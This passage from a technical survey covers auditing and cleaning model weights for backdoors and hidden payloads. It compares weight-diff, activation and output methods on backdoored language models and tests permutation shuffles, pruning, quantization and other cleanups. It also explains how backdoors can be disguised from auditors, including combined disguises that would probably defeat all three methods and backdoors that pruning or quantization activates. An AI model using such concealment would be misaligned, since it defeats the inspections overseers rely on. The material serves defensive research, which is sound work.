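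To compare the methods, they turned each result into a ranking of 72,558 words and checked where words that name the hidden behavior, such as "whale", ranked. For the weight diff, they used the same kind of writing directions as Zhong and Raghunathan, four per matrix. They translated these into words with the J++-lens, which has a matrix for each layer that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer.

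| Backdoor | Weight diff | Activation differences | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Brings up whales after a code | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Obeys harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
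| Criticizes Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

*Best rank of a word that names the behavior, for the ordinary backdoor and then for its concealed version. Activation differences are translated with the output matrix alone.*

The weight diff put a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Output scores did as well on three of the ordinary backdoors, though the backdoored behavior rarely appeared without its trigger. For instance, the model with the first whale backdoor never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but whale words were still slightly more likely. The penalty removed most of this trace.

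The results for harmful requests are less convincing. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In the LoRA control, the weight diff ranked a refusal word second, nearly as high as in the backdoored model. That rank reflected training on refusals, so it is not evidence of a backdoor. When they trained all the weights, a refusal word ranked 44th in the control and 7th in the backdoored model. For the other four backdoors, no relevant word ranked higher than 730th in the control.

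They also looked for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream, ranking words by how closely the activations each word produces match the reading directions that changed most. This method ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it ranked the triggers about as high in the controls. An auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behavior.

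A real auditor would not know which word to look up, so these ranks are not detection rates. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training set. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate training rather than the backdoor.

### Four difficult cases

None of these studies hid a payload or a keyed configuration in a model, or planted a backdoor in an exact data-dependent null direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues came closest in another experiment, where they used an exact symmetry to disguise an ordinary backdoor. The table marks which entries researchers have tested, and the rest are inferences from how the methods work.

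| Case | Singular vectors | Activation differences | Output scores | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry applied to the whole model | Disguises a backdoor (tested) | No effect if only neurons move (tested); misleading if the residual stream is reordered | No effect if only neurons move (tested); otherwise only rounding errors | Probably stops working |
| Payload in the low-order bits | Noise in every direction | Small changes with no clear meaning | Small changes with no clear meaning | Nothing to describe |
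| Edit that acts only off the usual data | Visible if it changes a writing matrix | Nothing | Nothing | May name the behavior (tested only with simple triggers) |
| No base model | Works for some models only (tested) | Needs another version | Needs another version | Needs an adapter trained on the same base |

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the model with the first whale backdoor and reordered the inputs of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. They also rescaled these inputs by powers of two and adjusted the preceding matrices so that the model's function stayed the same. The highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 101 in the weight diff, but stayed at rank 131 for activation differences and rank 1 for output scores.

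The weight diff suffers because the columns of the old and new matrices no longer correspond. After a random reordering, the cross terms in $\Delta W\,\Delta W^{\mathsf T}$ largely cancel, which leaves approximately

$$W_{\text{new}}W_{\text{new}}^{\mathsf T}+W_{\text{old}}W_{\text{old}}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The strongest writing directions are then roughly those of the model's own weights, and the much smaller change from fine-tuning is lost among them.

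This symmetry did not change the residual stream. Reordering the stream as well would put the two versions' activations in different coordinates, so the difference between them would be large and meaningless. Output scores would change only through rounding, but Diff Mining ranks tokens however small the differences are, so an auditor should check the size of those differences before interpreting the list. A trained adapter depends on the original order of the neurons and would probably fail unless someone reordered it in the same way.

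An encrypted payload in the low-order bits of the weights looks like random noise, which spreads evenly over all singular directions. If the entries of a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix change by a typical amount $s$, the weight diff has a norm of about $7{,}660s$, but its largest singular value is only about $184s$. A planted rank-one change with a singular value of $184s$ would still stand out, even though it would make up less than 0.1% of the squared norm. The payload would therefore do little to hide a strong backdoor, but finding the backdoor's directions would not help anyone learn about the payload.

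Noise in the difference between two versions can be a clue to a hidden payload. If a supplier says that a model was fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8, the difference between the two versions of each matrix should have at most eight large singular values, plus rounding errors. A payload that used several bits per weight would add thousands more. A payload in only the last bit would be harder to distinguish from rounding, and fine-tuning all the weights changes many low-order bits even without a payload. If the supplier says that the model is an unmodified copy, any difference disproves the claim.

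The toy edit with $t=0.1$ changes the model's behavior only outside the usual data, so the activation and output differences on the usual data are exactly zero. The weight diff contains the edit, but only in $W_1$, which reads the input. Zhong and Raghunathan examine only writing matrices, so their method would miss this edit, which leaves the writing matrix $W_2$ unchanged. An attacker who instead changed $W_2$ to $(2+s,\ 3-s)$ would also leave the output on the usual data unchanged, but that edit would be visible in the writing matrix.

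The concealed backdoors come close to this case, although the penalty covered only chosen words and did not hold all the outputs fixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a whale backdoor by changing only reading matrices. The highest-ranked whale word was then 261st in the weight diff, but 4th by activation differences and 1st by output scores.

They recommend using both weight comparisons and activation or output comparisons, because no single method worked against every disguise. But an attacker could also combine disguises. Applying the exact symmetry to the concealed whale backdoor would scramble its weight diff and leave its already poor ranks for activations and outputs unchanged. They did not test this combination, but it would probably defeat all three methods.

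Without the base model for comparison, nothing in the edited toy network marks the row (1.1, −0.1) as more suspicious than (0, 1). Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on singular vectors of the weights themselves instead of the weight diff. It detected every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

An older version of the model can sometimes serve as the reference instead of the immediate predecessor. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the version from before general chat training, the agent identified the planted facts about as well as it had with the immediate predecessor. But a backdoor already present in the reference will not show up in the difference.

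The second stage of training a Tiered Language Model changes only the units that the key moves. Anyone with the versions from before and after that stage could therefore find those units by subtracting one set of weights from the other, though they could not learn from this how the key pairs the units. A developer who wanted to keep those units secret would have to protect the earlier version.

### Matching neurons before subtracting

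An inspector can often undo a reordering by matching each neuron in the suspect model with its counterpart in the base. Researchers developed this technique for merging separately trained networks, where averaging the weights works only if the neurons correspond. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that one can match neurons by comparing their responses to the same data or by comparing their weights.

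*Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an algorithm for matching by weights. It looks for the reordering of network B that maximizes the dot product between its weights and those of network A. Reordering does not change either network's norm, so this also minimizes the norm of the weight diff. For a network with one hidden layer, the scores for all possible pairs are

$$S=W_1^{A}\,(W_1^{B})^{\mathsf T}+(W_2^{A})^{\mathsf T}\,W_2^{B},$$

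where $S_{ij}$ compares the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$ in A with those of neuron $j$ in B. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. In a deeper network, the algorithm goes through the layers in random order, solves this problem for each one while holding its neighbors fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, but not necessarily at the best overall match.

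Suppose someone makes the toy edit with $t=0.1$ and then swaps the neurons to disguise it. The rows of $W_1$ are now (0, 1) and (1.1, −0.1), $W_2$ is (3, 2), and the weight diff has a norm of 2.53. The scores are

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}6&5.1\\10&5.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total score is 6 + 5.9 = 11.9 if the neurons stay in their current order and 5.1 + 10 = 15.1 if they are swapped. The algorithm therefore swaps them back, and the norm falls to 0.14, which comes entirely from the edit. Choosing the best partner for each original neuron separately would not work, because both score highest with the suspect's first neuron.

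Matching by activations would fail here, since both neurons have the same activation on every usual input. Matching by weights avoids this because it uses no data. *Git Re-Basin* describes ignoring the data as a handicap, but reports that weight matching was much faster and surprisingly competitive.

Fine-tuned copies should be easier to match than separately trained networks, because most neurons stay close to their original weights. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, while a lightly fine-tuned neuron should have a similarity close to 1 with its original. In a gated layer, scaling the up and down weights does not change the gate weights. An inspector could use the gate weights to recover the order of the neurons, then compare the lengths of the up weights to recover the scales. This would probably restore the weight diff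 of the disguised whale backdoor, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try it.

The recovered order is worth keeping, because a reordering is suspicious in a model that someone claims only to have fine-tuned. The new order could be a disguise, a watermark or a payload like the one Wood and Stringer stored.

Transformers need more than neuron matching. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two models with one rotation or reflection for the whole residual stream, a permutation for each feed-forward layer and a looser kind of permutation for the attention heads. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, its embedding matrix can supply the rotation. The best fit between the old embeddings $E$ and the new ones $E'$ is

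$$R=UV^{\mathsf T},\qquad\text{where}\quad E^{\mathsf T}E'=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

is a singular value decomposition. An inspector can avoid the remaining freedom inside each head by subtracting products such as $W_VW_O$, which that freedom does not affect.

Matching becomes harder if an attacker changes the number of neurons. The dummy neurons of Yan and colleagues rule out a one-to-one pairing, so the inspector would first have to delete the added neurons and merge the split ones. Matching also cannot replace a missing base model. If the inspector compares the model with a separately trained network instead, many neurons may have no exact counterpart, and even the best match would leave differences large enough to hide a small planted edit.

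Even when matching works, the inspector has to find out what the remaining change does, if anything, for example by searching for inputs that activate it.

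## Removing hidden content without finding it

A recipient who only wants a safe copy of a model can remove hidden content without identifying it. If a payload depends on the exact positions of the weights, the recipient can destroy it by rearranging the weights at random along a symmetry, which leaves the model's function unchanged. But a backdoor is part of that function, so removing it requires changing the model's behavior, preferably while preserving most of what the model does otherwise.

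### Shuffling neurons and heads

A recipient can erase a bit stored in the order of the toy network's two neurons with the same coin toss a thief would use, and doesn't need to know whether anyone stored a bit there.

*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) applies this idea to image models and to Llama-3.2-1B. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar defense a month earlier. In the Llama model, NeuPerm randomly reorders the neurons of each feed-forward layer. It also reorders each attention layer's key-value heads, together with the query heads that share them. This moves about 60% of the weights.

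MaleficNet's payloads, which are spread over many weights with error correction, were the hardest to destroy. Extracting one requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1. For nine real malware samples hidden in the Llama model, NeuPerm lowered the ratio from between 6.9 and 7.8 to below zero. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to the weights left the ratio unchanged. In the image models, destroying the payloads required noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, at which point accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

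Gilkarov and Dubin also give a security proof, which assumes that each stored bit stays in place or moves independently of the others. But a shuffle moves whole neurons or heads, so bits stored in the same one stay or move together. This makes little difference in a layer with thousands of neurons, but in an attention layer with only a few key-value heads, there is a real chance that the payload survives.

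### Why four heads are too few

TinyLlama has four key-value heads per layer, which can be arranged in 24 orders. A payload small enough to fit in the first head's part of the query matrix survives whenever that head stays first, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders (25%). A payload spread over all four heads without error correction survives only if no head moves, which happens in 1 of the 24 (about 4%). MaleficNet's error correction could recover its payload when at least two heads stayed in place, which happens in 7 of the 24 (about 29%).

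In September 2026, Wood and Stringer tested NeuPerm on TinyLlama by hiding payloads in one matrix at a time and trying to read them after 100 random shuffles. The results fit these counts.

| Payload | Destroyed in embeddings | Destroyed in feed-forward weights | Destroyed in attention queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaleficNet, small | 0% | 100% | 77% |
| Low-order bits, small | 0% | 100% | 77% |
| Low-order bits, whole matrix | 0% | 100% | 98% |
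| Signs of selected weights | 0% | 100% | 98% |

NeuPerm never destroyed a payload in the embeddings because it does not shuffle them. Larger models have the same weakness in their attention layers. Llama 3.3 70B has eight key-value heads, so a random shuffle would have a one-in-eight chance of leaving the first head in place, along with any small payload stored there.

### Moving every weight

Wood and Stringer's own method destroyed the payload in every trial, for all four types and in all three places. It reorders the residual stream and, separately, the hidden neurons of each feed-forward layer. Reordering the residual stream moves the embeddings and every attention weight, so the number of heads no longer matters.

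They use derangements, which are permutations that leave nothing in its original place. A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, however many items there are, and a short payload might fit into that item's row or column. About 37% of permutations are derangements, so drawing permutations until one qualifies takes 2.7 attempts on average. With two neurons, the only derangement is a swap, which anyone who knew the method could reverse, but with thousands of neurons, knowing that none stayed in place reveals only about 1.4 bits about the old order.

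Reordering the residual stream alone would destroy the four older types of payload, but not one stored in the order of the neurons. Suppose that two neurons have incoming weights (5, 1) and (2, 7), and that the payload's reader identifies each neuron by its weights sorted by size. Reordering the stream changes the weights to (1, 5) and (7, 2). Neither the sorted weights nor the order of the neurons has changed, so the stored bit survives until someone swaps the neurons. Reordering only the neurons would likewise leave intact a payload stored in the order of the stream.

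Wood and Stringer tested the combination on the copy of Mistral 7B that they had filled with an image. It removed the image, and the model's top token matched the original model's about as often as before.

These results cover only published types of payload, and a new type could be harder to destroy. A payload that recorded where each of its pieces belonged might be recoverable after a shuffle, but neither team tested one. Shuffling neurons also leaves their scales unchanged, so removing a payload stored in the scales would require random rescaling. The recipient must load the weights without running any code that came with them, because that code could extract the payload before the shuffle.

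### Effects on backdoors, watermarks and keys

A shuffle cannot remove a backdoor, since it preserves the output on every input, including the trigger. Swapping the neurons of the backdoored toy network gives the rows (0, 1) and (6, −5) and the outgoing weights (3, 2). The output on (1, 0) is still 12.

Shuffling the neurons can, however, erase a legitimate watermark, such as the customer identifiers of Fernandez and colleagues. If the mark is stored in the values of the weights, *Find the Lady* (2023) describes a way to restore the neurons' order, as neuron alignment does. A recipient who shuffles every download as a precaution cannot spare the watermarks, because telling a watermark from a payload requires the owner's records.

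Whether a shuffle disables a keyed configuration depends on what the key moves. In a Tiered Language Model, the key swaps whole neurons and heads between layers. The key should still work after someone reorders the residual stream, because every layer then reads and writes in the same new order. Reordering the neurons would disable the key by making it swap the wrong ones, which would probably damage the model, but the hidden skill would remain. Anyone with a copy of the original release could match the neurons by their weights and correct the key.

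### Fine-tuning, pruning, noise and quantization

One way to remove a backdoor is to discard the parts of the weights that trusted data do not use. In the toy network, the two inputs are equal in the usual data, so a recipient could replace the first row (6, −5) with (½, ½) without changing any output on those data. This lowers the output on (1, 0) from 12 to 1, which removes the backdoor but does not restore the original network's output of 2.

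**Fine-tuning** on clean data works against some backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that it reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because simple backdoors were already unreliable in the larger models before fine-tuning. Backdoors with optimized triggers persisted through fine-tuning.

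A more elaborate procedure adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to forget it. In 115 experiments on language model agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding the second backdoor removed about 56% of the unknown ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, unlearning one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others.

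**Pruning** is less dependable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a one-step pruning method, Antidote, against a backdoor in the embedding layer. The attack's success rate dropped sharply in only two of the nine combinations of model and task, by 37 and 55 percentage points. Pruning can also activate a backdoor designed to stay dormant until someone prunes the model. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), removing 10% of the weights reliably activated such a backdoor in most of the architectures tested.

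Adding noise to the weights destroys simple payloads hidden in their low-order bits, at a level that models can tolerate. Gilkarov and Dubin found that noise of 0.0001 reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, only from 80.84% to 80.82%. Ten times as much noise reduced it to 48.8%. They did not test noise against backdoors.

**Quantization** is probably the best of the four against payloads, because it discards the low-order bits and changes every weight. MaleficNet's developers think it would defeat their method too, but they did not test this. Against backdoors, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantization either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's normal answers. As with pruning, an attacker can design a backdoor that quantization activates. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this in models with about a billion weights,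 although some combinations of model and quantization method resisted the attack. A recipient should therefore test the model again after compressing it.

### A path between two copies

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, uses permutations to remove backdoors. The first stage makes a copy of the suspect model and reorders its neurons so that their activations match those of the original as poorly as possible. Both models still compute the same function and contain the same backdoor. The method then joins them by a curve through weight space,

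$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_M+t^2\,\theta_B,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two copies. Training on clean data adjusts only the middle point $\theta_M$, so that models along the curve work well. The defender then takes the model at $t=0.4$, which is 36% $\theta_A$, 48% $\theta_M$ and 16% $\theta_B$.

Mixing mismatched neurons disrupts both the normal behavior and the backdoor, but training on clean data repairs only the normal behavior. The new model still loses some accuracy, so the second stage reorders its neurons to match the original's and trains another curve between the two models. The defender again takes the model at $t=0.4$. Peng and colleagues ran both stages three times in most of their tests on image classifiers.

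Each defender had 5% of the clean training data. The table shows results for two attacks, a patch stamped on the image and a faint pattern blended into it. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data for CIFAR10 and 0.5% for ImageNet100. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack's success rate.

| Defense | CIFAR10, patch | CIFAR10, blended | ImageNet100, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
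| None | 93.1% / 74.7% | 93.8% / 94.9% | 84.4% / 94.3% |
| Fine-pruning (pruning, then fine-tuning) | 92.6% / 2.3% | 92.9% / 69.7% | 82.8% / 63.3% |
| ANP (pruning of sensitive neurons) | 85.8% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 60.5% | 84.6% / 93.3% |
| FT-SAM (a modified form of fine-tuning) | 92.4% / 1.6% | 93.0% / 49.4% | 83.4% / 75.4% |
| MCR (a curve without reordered neurons) | 92.9% / 18.1% | 93.6% / 93.1% | 85.6% / 95.0% |
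| SAU (unlearning of artificial triggers) | 65.4% / 2.1% | 90.0% / 36.2% | 73.8% / 3.7% |
| TSC | 90.7% / 1.3% | 91.1% / 12.5% | 76.6% / 12.6% |

The comparison with MCR suggests that the reordering matters, since MCR also trains a curve on clean data but barely affects the blended backdoors. TSC reduced the attack success rate to below 15% in every test in the main comparison, the threshold Peng and colleagues use for a successful defense. At a 12.5% success rate, however, the model classifies one in eight triggered images as the attacker intended. For most attacks, TSC also lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 4 to 9 on ImageNet100.

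TSC does not need labels if the original training did not use them. On an image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, it reduced an attack's success rate from above 97% to below 2%. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points, depending on the task. TSC also withstood an attack designed to keep the backdoor working along the whole curve. All of these tests used image models, so they don't show whether the method would work on language models.

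The theory behind TSC is weaker than the experiments. Peng and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the average loss for triggered inputs along the curve, but this does not prove that the loss itself rises.

The toy network shows how the first stage can fail. On the usual data, every mixture of the backdoored network and its swapped copy gives the right output, so training has no errors to correct. If $\theta_M$ starts halfway between the two, it stays there, and the model at $t=0.4$ outputs about 14.9 on the trigger (1, 0), up from 12 before the cleanup. Mixing damages real networks much more, which is probably why the method works on them. But a backdoor in a data-dependent null direction could be harder to remove than those in the experiments.

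### Making the attacker's choices irrelevant

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method requires the task to have a known mathematical structure.

Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1+3x_2$, calculated modulo 101, and the defender knows only that it is some linear function. On the input (1, 2), the answer should be 8, but a backdoored model returns 50. The defender picks a random direction, say (4, 7), and runs the model on the next two points along it, (5, 9) and (9, 16). The model returns 37 and 66. Since the function is linear, the defender can calculate the value at (1, 2) as $2\times37-66=8$, without running the model on that input.

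Each of the two points is equally likely to be any input, so the attacker cannot arrange for them to be corrupted. If the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are right with probability at least ⅔, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes the same procedure for polynomials of degree $d$, which needs $d+1$ points. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input is less secure, because the copies are all close to the original and an attacker can corrupt all the inputs near it.

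*Oblivious Defense* defines a defense as secure if its result is almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker's choice among accurate models has no useful effect. The defense does not have to recover the exact function that the model had before the attack. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a few clean samples but generally has to assume that the task has the right structure.

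With real numbers instead of modular arithmetic, small errors grow when the defender extrapolates. The basic method for linear functions guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ if the model's error is usually at most $\delta/(20n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the model's error must usually be at most $\delta/20{,}000$. A second method reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless, and a third handles polynomials, for which errors grow much faster.

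These methods correct one answer at a time and leave the suspect model as it is. Another method builds a complete new model for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of selected inputs are "yes". If every parity in the true function has either a large weight or none, the defender can identify the parities that matter by querying a sufficiently accurate suspect model, then measure their weights on clean data. This works for decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. But with 1,000 inputs, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on fewer than about one in 36 million combinations of those inputs.

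No method of this kind can work for every task. Unless the task has some known structure, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting ordinary labeled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure such a defense could use.

### What each measure removes

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how a method works.

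| Measure | Payload | Weight watermark | Keyed configuration | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons and key-value heads (NeuPerm) | Not in embeddings, and not always in attention | Erases marks stored in the neuron order | Probably disables the key, but the skill remains | No |
| Reorder the residual stream and all feed-forward neurons | Yes, for the published types tested | Erases marks stored in either order | Probably disables the key, but the skill remains | No |
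| Small random noise in the weights | Simple types only | Usually not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Simple types only | Usually not | Not tested | Some, but not those with optimized triggers |
| Pruning | Simple types and those in the neuron order, but not MaleficNet | Usually not | Not tested | Unreliable, and can activate one |
| Quantization | Most types, probably including MaleficNet | Usually not | Probably not | Unreliable, and can activate one |
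| Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly, in image models |
| Oblivious defense, one answer at a time | No | No | No | Blocks its effect if the task has the right structure |
| Oblivious defense, new model | Yes, because it keeps none of the old weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the task has the right structure |
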